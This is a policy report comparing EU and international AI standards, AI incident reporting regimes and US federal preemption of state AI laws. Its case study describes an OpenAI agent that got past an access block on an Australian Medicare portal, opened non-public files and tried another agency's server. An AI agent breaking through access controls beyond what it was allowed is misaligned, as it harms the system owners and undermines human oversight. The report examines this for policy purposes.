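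Mattli and Büthe argued in *Setting International Standards* (2003) that standards disputes are largely about who bears the costs of switching to a common standard. Countries whose practice differs from the standard have to redesign products, retrain staff and replace equipment. Those who shape the text early usually win, because the others have already settled on a solution by the time later objections arrive. To get involved early, companies need to hear about a proposal in time and have someone to represent them effectively.

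In their account, this depends on how well a country's own institutions fit the international body. In Europe, companies work through one national standards body, which sends a single position to both CEN and ISO. The United States has hundreds of competing private standards organisations, and ANSI, which represents the country in ISO, has limited control over them. The Europeans therefore tend to learn of proposals earlier and present a united position, and American companies more often have to switch standards.

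Some evidence on AI fits this argument. By the time EN 18286 appeared, companies had built procedures around ISO/IEC 42001, and those that sell high-risk systems in Europe must now pay to extend them. Governments also act as if early preparation matters. NIST is using its zero drafts to try to overcome the American weakness that Mattli and Büthe described.

Mattli and Büthe's theory explains the central decision less well. Europeans were well placed in the international committee. The dashboard shows experts from Austria and France editing international texts on transparency and robustness, and Smith edited both the international logging standard and EN 18286. If good representation had been enough, Europe should have obtained an international management standard it could use. The theory explains who prevails inside an international body, but the EU could also act outside that body by writing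 its own standard and giving it legal effect.

The rival explanation, that the laws have different aims, better accounts for which texts Europe adopted and which it replaced. An international glossary is useful under any law, so JTC 21 adopted it. It wrote its own texts where the Act protects people in ways the international standards did not. China did much the same when it adopted 42001 but wrote separate rules on what generative models may produce. If Europe had mainly wanted to spare its companies the cost of switching, it would have had little reason to adopt 42001 as a European standard in 2026.

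The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than two years before ISO and IEC published 42001, so it can't have designed the law to exclude the finished standard. In an early JRC report, *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (2023), Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues found that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements. They expected European standards to fill many of the gaps.

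Different laws don't always require different standards. European and American regulators both use ISO 13485, a quality management standard for medical devices written "for regulatory purposes". The title of EN 18286 has almost the same phrase, with the AI Act added. Medical device regulators in both places wanted safe products and could require companies to have a quality system. For AI, the EU has a law that allows regulators to require one and the United States does not, so the American side had little use for an international standard built around regulatory duties.

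The refusal to give ISO/IEC 42001 legal effect was therefore mostly reasonable, and not in itself a coordination failure. The decision to develop risk management separately is more doubtful, because a common core might have been possible and the outside world must now deal with another vocabulary of risk. Mattli and Büthe's account would have more support if the EU proposed EN 18286 as the basis for an international standard, because everyone else would then face the cost of switching.

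### Alignment in 2025 and 2026

The most useful alignment so far is in an annex to the draft of EN 18286, which has tables matching its clauses to those of ISO 9001 and ISO 42001. The law firm CMS concludes that most organisations can adapt their existing systems instead of rebuilding them. But neither the tables nor the adoption of ISO 42001 as a European standard in March 2026 changes the legal position.

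In April 2025, Faveri and colleagues recommended that governments refer to international standards such as 42001 in their own laws, and pointed to the EU's harmonised standards as a comparable practice. The European case shows a limit to this advice. A government can easily refer to an international standard if it only wants companies to manage AI sensibly, but if following the standard is to give companies legal protection, the standard has to contain what the law requires.

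In December 2025, ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union held a summit on AI standards in Seoul and issued a joint statement that gave human rights a larger place in their work. The statement addresses the JRC's main complaint in principle, but it did not amend ISO/IEC 42001, and a future international standard would still need clauses that a regulator could check.

The Commission's reform proposal of October 2026 would also coordinate European positions in international bodies more closely and make more use of technical specifications written elsewhere, according to Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026). A centre of experts would advise on standardisation. Closer coordination would help Europe win arguments in ISO and IEC, but any text agreed there or taken from elsewhere would still have to fit the law.

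### What a developer has to do twice

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its certification work if it wants to sell recruitment software in Europe. Draft EN 18286 takes its definitions of terms such as "competence" and "corrective action" from a template that ISO uses for all its management standards. It also says that a provider need not maintain a separate quality management system.

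| Task | What exists under ISO/IEC 42001 | What EN 18286 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Records, training and internal audits | A working system | Coverage of the AI Act's requirements |
| Assessing risk | The organisation's own criteria | Explicit attention to health, safety and fundamental rights |
| Complying with the law | A general expectation | A strategy for complying with the AI Act |
| After the sale | Monitoring and a plan for informing users | Post-market monitoring and reports to authorities |

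The company doesn't need a second certificate. For most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, including hiring, providers assess their own systems without an outside body. The company also doesn't have to use EN 18286. But it must do the European assessment for each high-risk system, even if an auditor has already approved the whole organisation. EN 18286 also relies partly on other standards. For more on fundamental rights, the October 2025 draft refers readers to an annex of the risk management standard, which is still unfinished.

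NIST's guidance creates no extra federal duty for this company, so the company can use as much or as little of the guidance as it likes. If the company also offers a chatbot to the public in China, it will probably have to build a separate set of test questions and have people judge the answers by Chinese rules. It can reuse the testing software and some of the staff, but few of the results.

A company that first assesses its product by the European criteria can reuse most of the results for ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard lets it choose criteria at least as strict. If it starts with criteria based on its own commercial risks, it may have to repeat the assessment for Europe.

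## AI incident databases and reporting duties

Laws on AI incidents differ over what a company must report, to whom and how soon, and none of them seems to have required a report of one incident in 2026. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent was researching public medical spending in Australia when it was blocked from some of the data on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent bypassed the block and opened non-public files. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. No Australian law obliged the company to report the break-in, and the European and Californian rules probably didn't either.

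### Press databases and confidential reports

The two best-known public collections of AI incidents rely mainly on news reports. Anyone can submit an event to the AI Incident Database, and its editors review each submission. They accept alleged harms and near misses, so an entry isn't proof that an AI system hurt anyone. The OECD launched its AI Incidents Monitor in 2023. The monitor's software searches widely read news outlets and sorts the events it finds by harm, industry and country. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the OECD's plan to also let people submit events directly.

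AI incident databases show what kinds of harm occur, but not how often. A rise in entries can mean more accidents, wider use of AI or more journalists covering the subject. Events inside a company, or in a country whose newspapers have few readers abroad, may never appear. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) adds that the databases often lack the information a developer would need to prevent a repeat. Most of the top contributors to the AI Incident Database come from civil society, and neither industry nor government has given such databases much support.

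A company that must report incidents to an authority can give it information that journalists can't get, such as the model's instructions, its logs, and failures that nobody outside the company noticed. But the duty covers only the companies and events named in the law, so an official count could leave out a widely reported fraud committed with a small company's model. Authorities also usually keep the reports confidential.

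The two kinds of record are more useful together, because comparing them gives an estimate of the total number of events. Suppose one database holds 200 events from a given year, another holds 100, and 50 appear in both. The first then contains half of the events in the second. If the two were compiled independently, the first probably contains about half of all events, which puts the true total near 400. The estimate depends on someone recognising the 50 matching entries. It is too low if both databases draw on the same newspapers, because the overlap is then larger than chance would produce.

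Aviation's records are good enough to estimate what share of incidents gets reported, which nobody can yet do for AI. Wei and Heim cite a study estimating that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system. Air traffic staff supplied another 7% of all reports and added information to a further 7% that someone else had already filed.

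### One entry, several or none

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an AI hazard.

The Medicare break-in is hard to classify. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, OpenAI found no evidence that patient records had been accessed. The agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and the Australian deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor. It looks more like a hazard than an incident, unless unauthorised entry counts as a harm. A list restricted to incidents might leave it out, but the AI Incident Database could include it as a near miss.

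The number of events is also unclear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* refers to a breach of the health portal and three other government websites. Marles said that contact with the other three had been normal and had involved only public information. Documents tabled in parliament in November show that the agent had first tried, and failed, to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. An editor could reasonably record one event, two or four, or combine them in a single entry with the July attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because OpenAI found the Australian activity while reviewing that attack.

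Harm that accumulates is even harder to count. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) mentions the sexual deepfakes that people made with the chatbot Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 images an hour. These could count as one incident or millions. OpenAI has estimated that around 500,000 people who use ChatGPT in a given week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such a problem has no date or place, so a form designed for accidents can't record it.

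The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) addresses part of the problem for banks by requiring them to combine related computer failures that share a root cause and assess them as one incident. Gomez and colleagues found no working rule of this kind in the AI Act or in SB 53, California's law on frontier models.

### The OECD's common form

A common reporting form could help even if every country kept its own definition of a reportable event. The OECD framework that Perset and colleagues describe is an attempt to create such a form. The Global Partnership on AI, an international body linked to the OECD, approved it in December 2024, and the OECD published it early in 2025.

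Its drafters collected 88 possible criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its incident monitor, its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database. They kept ten criteria that appear in at least three of the four and added nineteen that fill gaps, which makes 29. Seven are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the event
- how the AI system is related to it
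- who is submitting the report
- supporting material
- severity, on a scale from hazard to disaster
- the type of harm

Perset and colleagues make the date, the country, the name of the system and the name of its developer optional in an incident report. A complete report could therefore describe a chatbot that gave someone dangerous medical advice without identifying the chatbot or the country. Analysts need these details to tell whether two reports concern the same event. Leaving them optional makes sense for members of the public, who may not know them and might abandon a longer form. But Perset and colleagues allow anyone who builds a reporting system to make more criteria mandatory, and a government could easily do so for developers, who know which model they were running and when.

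The OECD's framework is voluntary. The OECD encourages national authorities to test it, but no government appears to have adopted it as the form for legally required reports. The EU has come closest. The European Commission says its own guidance on incident reports seeks alignment with the OECD's monitor and framework, but the Commission can still use a different template.

Perset and colleagues warned that aligning reporting systems after countries have built them would be costly and inefficient. The EU and California nevertheless wrote separate rules, and other governments are now preparing theirs.

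### Four reporting regimes

The EU has two sets of rules for reporting AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. The Act separately requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as having systemic risk. Companies can sign the code of practice to show that they meet this second duty. In the US, California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless Congress overrides the state laws first.

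| | What counts | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 73** | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | Market surveillance authority of the member state where the incident occurred | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement |
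| **EU code of practice** | The same harms, with a separate deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for cybersecurity; 10 for a death; 15 for the rest |
| **California, SB 53** | Catastrophic harm; stolen weights or loss of control that gets people hurt; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
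| **New York, RAISE Act** | Largely the same as in California | New York State, which has an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |

The European definition comes from Article 3(49) of the Act (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). The code's deadlines apply to the first report. Signatories then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

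The deadlines differ less than the thresholds. California counts harm as catastrophic only if a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Companies can apply these figures easily, but very few events will reach them. In an example from Gomez and colleagues, a cyber breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm would meet neither threshold. The European thresholds are lower but vaguer. A developer has to decide when harm to someone's health becomes "serious" and which of the many EU laws protecting fundamental rights its model may have infringed.

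DORA lies between the two, with several moderate thresholds for financial firms, including failures that affect more than 100,000 clients or last over 24 hours. Regulators could set similar thresholds for AI, but they would need a different measure for psychological harm.

Most of the triggers also require that harm has already happened. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report a single case of smallpox whether or not it has spread. A developer that finds its model has helped a user with a biological weapon may never learn what the user did next, so a duty to report only confirmed harm could take effect too late.

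The Commission has tried to make the European definition easier to apply. In September 2025 it published draft guidelines on Article 73 with examples, a reporting template and an explanation of how the article fits with other reporting laws. It took comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but it isn't clear that the Commission has adopted one.

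Postponing the high-risk rules has made the guidelines less urgent. Article 73 of the EU AI Act applies from 2 August 2026, but it is uncertain how much providers must report before the postponed rules begin.

### The Medicare case under each regime

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models got into the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States). The company's security team had documented the event by 12 August, after searching the records of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs".

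On 10 September OpenAI emailed an inbox for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff opened the message the following afternoon and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI institute heard about it nine days after the email.

Would any of the four regimes have produced an earlier warning? OpenAI knew of the event by 12 August at the latest, so the deadlines can be counted from that day:

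| | Was a report due? | Where and when it would have been due, if required |
|---|---|---|
| **AI Act, Article 73** | No | No EU authority was responsible; 15 days would have ended on 27 August |
| **EU code of practice** | Doubtful | AI Office, by 17 August |
| **California, SB 53** | Probably not | Office of Emergency Services, by 27 August |
| **New York, RAISE Act** | No, because it was not yet in force | New York State, by 15 August |

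Article 73 didn't apply because the agent wasn't a high-risk system on the EU market and the event took place in Australia.

The EU code, which OpenAI has signed, offers the best argument for reporting the incident. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But the Australian government itself described the harm as minor, and the Act's duties concern models that companies put on the EU market, so OpenAI could have argued that those duties did not cover an internal agent's visit to an Australian server.

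Because nobody was hurt, only the deception clause in California's law comes close to covering the incident. It applies when a model deceives its own developer to subvert the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agent is known to have bypassed the portal's controls, but these belonged to Services Australia, so the clause does not appear to apply. New York's definition would probably have led to the same result had the law been in force.

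Even a valid report would have gone to EU or Californian authorities. The AI Office could have contacted the Australian government, but neither Article 73 nor the code obliges it to warn a government outside the EU. California's emergency office may pass reports to other state bodies and to the federal government, which could then have told Australia. The United States agreed a channel for AI incidents with China in September 2026, but that doesn't help Australia. Under all four regimes, Australia would have depended on a foreign official or OpenAI choosing to warn it.

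A reporting deadline that starts at discovery could also have shortened only the 29 days OpenAI took to send the email after it had found and documented the break-in. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in 92 days after it happened. Finding and documenting it took OpenAI up to 54 days, and the last nine days passed inside the Australian government.

There is some evidence that better monitoring can shorten the first part. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, who told an Australian parliamentary hearing in October that the company now watches training runs in real time, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. Kwon said this had let OpenAI tell the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. One case under intense political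 pressure proves little about ordinary practice, but the difference is large.

The last nine days would have been easier to avoid. Each government could name a contact and require that emails about AI agents go to that contact, at almost no cost.

### When one government should tell another

Gomez and colleagues propose a procedure for deciding which incidents other governments need to hear about. An official works through eight criteria in order:

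1. Did AI help cause the event?
2. Do existing rules exclude it, as they may for military systems?
3. Does it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, stolen model weights, or a developer's loss of control?
4. Does it share a root cause with earlier events, so that they should be judged together?
5. What kind of harm has it done, and how severe is the harm?
6. Does containing it require international coordination?
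7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

Officials escalate an event at once if it meets the third criterion, without waiting for proof of harm, or if it has done severe harm and crosses borders. They issue an alert, which means sharing information or offering help, for a near miss, or for a milder event that is relevant to other countries. They discard everything else.

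The researchers tried the procedure on ten incidents. They escalated five, including a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used AI, issued alerts for two and discarded three. They judged it reliable for sudden, severe events in which the role of AI was clear. It worked less well for harm that built up slowly. The researchers escalated both the Grok deepfakes and the psychological harm to chatbot users, although neither reached the "severe" level in any single category by the scale's own figures. Escalating them depended on adding up harm across many people, and the severity scale doesn't explain how to do that.

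The procedure's designers ran this test themselves, without an independent list of right answers. It shows where the criteria are hard to apply, but not how many dangerous events officials would miss. A better test would compare the decisions of officials in several countries who were given the same incident files.

The procedure would at least have produced an alert in the Medicare case, because the agent's action crossed a border and revealed a weakness relevant to every government with an old website. The third criterion would have required immediate escalation if an agent that breaks into a foreign government's server without instructions counts as out of its developer's control. An official might argue that it doesn't, because OpenAI could have stopped the agent if anyone had been watching.

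However, someone would have had to start the procedure. Gomez and colleagues stress that escalation depends first on data and then on agreed definitions, and until 10 September only OpenAI had the data. An international rule on warnings between governments would not have helped Australia unless a government had already received a report.

### Why companies hold back, and the replies

At the October hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted that notifying Australia was at their own discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Kwon said that staff had treated the break-in as a technical matter, had wanted to contact their technical counterparts, and had been trying to work out what standard to apply. This may well be true, but it was also convenient for OpenAI, which had to explain why its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in early September and didn't mention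 the break-in. Kwon said Altman hadn't yet been told.

Liability is the most obvious reason companies don't report incidents. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and an unreported incident has a 20% chance of being discovered anyway. Staying silent then has an expected cost of $2 million plus 20% of any penalty for not reporting, so reporting is cheaper only if the penalty exceeds $40 million. The Medicare case suggests the chance of discovery can be low, since Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems failed to detect the breach.

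Very large fines may not be enough. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), thinks it is almost impossible to fine such wealthy companies enough, and would make the people who run them criminally liable. Making reporting cheaper could also help. If a prompt report reduces the company's cost from 10 to 5, the penalty for not reporting only has to exceed 15.

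Australia's rapid review of the case made 18 recommendations, including to consider a mandatory reporting duty with a time limit and to explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses. These protections would be modelled on Australia's existing "limited use" rule, which restricts how agencies can use information a company gives them about a cyber attack. The review also recommended considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Companies might be less willing to report incidents if their reports could become evidence of that offence, so the protections and the offence need to be designed together.

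Wei and Heim looked at how other fields handle this conflict. They examined American reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They compared the systems along seven dimensions:

- the policy goal
- who submits and who receives reports
- whether reports concern safety, rights or security
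- whether they cover only actual harm or also near misses and hazards
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

Few incident reporting systems try both to learn from accidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims call for opposite designs. People report their own mistakes more freely to someone who can't fine them. Wei and Heim suggest that governments may need separate systems for the two purposes. In eight of the nine industries studied, reporting went beyond independent databases like those that AI incident reporting mostly relies on.

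Several reporting systems can also reach more people than one. The US aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, including pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. Reports of pesticide poisoning come from farm workers, doctors, laboratories and poison control centres. Many AI failures may likewise be known only to a business customer, a user or a junior engineer.

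Wei and Heim chose industries with well-established incident reporting, so their study can identify what these systems have in common but not how much they improved safety. Aviation also differs from AI in that flights and aircraft can be counted and crashes are hard to hide, whereas an AI company can go two months without noticing an incident. The argument for separating learning from punishment still applies to AI because it depends on the motives of the people who report incidents, not on the technology.

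### Secrecy, security and embarrassment

Companies also have commercial secrets. A full report might reveal an unreleased model or a training method, and the government receiving it could pass these details to a domestic competitor. But an affected government rarely needs them. In its email to Services Australia, OpenAI explained how the model had made the server carry out instructions without an account and what the model had read, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The email included almost nothing a competitor could use, so protecting trade secrets was a poor reason to send it a month late.

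Security is a better reason to limit who sees a report. Anyone who learned how the agent had got in could have tried the same method until Services Australia repaired the portal. The usual practice for software flaws is to tell the owner first and others after the repair, when the CVE programme's shared numbering lets everyone refer to the same flaw. This is a reason to tell the victim quickly and wait before telling the public and other governments.

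A low threshold also makes officials miss important reports. OpenAI's email sat unopened for almost 36 hours among messages from the public. If a law required companies to report every near miss in the same way as a death, officials would need many more staff to read the reports. Setting different deadlines for different kinds of event, as the EU code does, is a sensible compromise, especially if companies can report minor events in monthly batches.

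Governments also withhold information about incidents. The Australian documents show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready to. In November the government published the review's recommendations but not its findings. It may have had good security reasons, but a full account would also have had to explain why nobody had noticed the intrusion, and other governments could have learned from that explanation. Officials could share the method of attack and the cause of the failure without naming the agency, much as safety investigators remove a pilot's name.

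### What Australia plans

In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce a law in 2027 and create a regulator that can impose significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the announcement includes no start date, no thresholds and no protection for companies that report, although the review had asked the government to explore such protection.

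A committee of the Australian parliament has proposed placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report incidents and safety findings, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). These experts could have shortened the 29 days between OpenAI's discovery and its email, because the company would not have decided alone when to disclose the discovery. But Australia would have trouble imposing this on a company that does its research in California, and dozens of governments can't each send their own expert.

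The same difficulty affects ordinary reporting duties. If an agent breaks into servers in twenty countries that have each copied Australia's approach, its developer must meet up to twenty deadlines using twenty definitions. A large company can afford the lawyers. The more serious problem is that the people who understand the incident would spend its first days filling in forms, and no government would be responsible for combining the reports. A shared form with required fields for date, country and model name would greatly reduce this work, and Australia could still adopt one because it has not yet written its own.

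## The United States federal government and the states

Congress could replace the states' differing reporting duties for AI developers with a single rule, a power that no body has across countries. But by December 2026 Congress had passed no law on frontier models, while California, New York and Illinois had each passed one. The Trump administration had spent a year trying to override state AI laws without a federal statute to replace them.

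### One rule or fifty

President Trump set out the federal case in his executive order of 11 December 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that fifty sets of rules make compliance harder, especially for start-ups, and that some states interfere with interstate commerce by regulating conduct beyond their borders. He also argued that cumbersome regulation could make the country lose a race with "adversaries", which in AI mainly means China, and he accused states of forcing ideological bias into models.

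The best-known estimate of the cost comes from the chief economist of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, who estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that this figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so it is a poor measure of what companies spend on compliance. CCIA also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but probably few of them concerned frontier models. The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes most start-ups.

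The argument about borders is stronger. A developer trains one model for the whole country and is unlikely to write a separate safety plan for each state, so the strictest large state can in effect set the rule for everyone. Frazier and Thierer, in *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, complain that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York want to impose their will on the rest of the country. People in Texas may bear some of the burden of California's rules, but they cannot vote for its legislators. This argument is weaker in court, because in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court upheld a California law on pork and refused to treat state laws as invalid merely because they have large effects in other states.

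How much state laws matter to the race with China depends on what they require. Publishing a safety plan and reporting rare accidents costs little compared with training a frontier model. A law that can stop a model's release matters more, and New York's legislature passed one.

The states argue first that nobody else has acted. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as the test bed for governing frontier models in the absence of federal action. This view has Republican support too. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's legislature, wants AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a debate in December 2026. State officials also answer to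 the people who are harmed. A family in Salt Lake City whose child has been hurt by a chatbot can reach a state legislator much more easily than a federal agency.

Fiefia would nevertheless leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, and child safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Under that division, most of what the frontier laws cover would be a federal responsibility. The states' case for regulating frontier models is therefore mainly that the federal government has not done so, and it would be much weaker if Congress passed a good law.

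### A year of attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar state AI laws without first agreeing on a federal one. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. A later attempt to put preemption into the annual defence bill failed in early December, and Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws about a week afterwards.

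An executive order can't displace state law by itself. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override conflicting state laws, and so do regulations that agencies issue with a statute's authority. Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws". The order instead puts pressure on the states through lawsuits, money and federal agencies:

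- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The Commerce Department had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws.
- States on the list lose access to part of a federal broadband fund, and agencies may make other grants conditional on a state not enforcing its law.
- Within 90 days of the list, the Federal Communications Commission must start considering a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws.

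The Commerce Department must also look for laws that violate the First Amendment, which protects free speech, by compelling developers to disclose information. The frontier laws consist largely of disclosure requirements, so this is the most likely ground for challenging them in court. No such challenge had led to a judgment by December 2026.

The Justice Department's main case concerned Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which dealt with discrimination by algorithms. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued first, and Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department joined in April. The department objected to what one official called "woke DEI ideology", and Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* says its complaint cites the executive order. Colorado agreed not to enforce the act against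 xAI while the court considered a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. On 14 May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower law to replace the act.

The administration can claim this as a success, but Polis had told the legislature of his reservations when he signed the original act, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). The lawsuit may only have hastened a change he already wanted.

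xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that generate realistic nude images of people. The Justice Department filed a statement supporting the company, as Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reports. On 4 September the judge refused to suspend the ban, mainly because xAI had waited until days before it took effect. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI appealed the same day. Developers cannot tell from either case whether the duties in SB 53 would survive a challenge.

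In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, under which federal law would impliedly preempt a state law like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. A court might not defer to the statement even if the commission adopts it.

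Congress came closer to a bargain in 2026. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, the draft would have required federal audits of leading developers twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Fiefia objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI."

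The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. The bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under section 9(b), states could not impose any "new substantive obligations" on developers to report incidents, undergo outside audits or disclose risks. States would keep their rules for companies and people who use AI, their protections for minors and their control over their own purchases.

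On 19 November Trahan proposed to turn this ceiling into a floor. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 15 days and a state's were three. A ceiling would let a developer take 15 days everywhere, while a floor would let the state keep its three-day rule and would override only weaker state rules. A floor is harder to apply when a state sets a shorter deadline but counts fewer events as incidents, because someone would have to decide whether its law is "more protective" overall.

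Elections in November 2026 gave the Democrats both houses of Congress from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. The Democrats have too few seats for either, so neither a floor that Republicans reject nor a ceiling that Democrats reject is likely to become law before 2029. The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes.

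### How New York moved towards California

The states, by contrast, have voluntarily agreed on a good deal. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's governor signed SB 53. As passed, the New York act would have barred the release of models that pose certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislative leaders agreed to rewrite it to resemble California's law, and the legislature made the changes in early 2026.

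| | RAISE Act as passed in 2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| **Main companies covered** | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million |
| **Scale of harm** | 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage |
| **Releasing a dangerous model** | Forbidden if the risk of such harm is unreasonable | No ban |
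| **Highest fine** | $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| **New supervisory office** | None | In the Department of Financial Services |

New York kept its shorter reporting deadline and gained an office of its own, but otherwise largely adopted California's definitions and duties. In the payoff game at the start, this is the outcome where one government adopts the other's standard. New York made a large concession by giving up the release ban, the part of its act that would have let the state block a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) had praised New York's original act for giving the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it. The group, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, also complained that SB 53 can become out of date.

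Illinois's SB 315 then added a requirement for independent audits. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set", with shared scope, definitions and core obligations. Intention is hard to prove, and a legislature that starts from another state's text gets much the same result without coordinating. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same priorities in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and says a possible federal bill draws on them too.

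Support for the common core is also broad. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). A company that already has to comply with its home state's law is better off if others copy that law than if they write their own.

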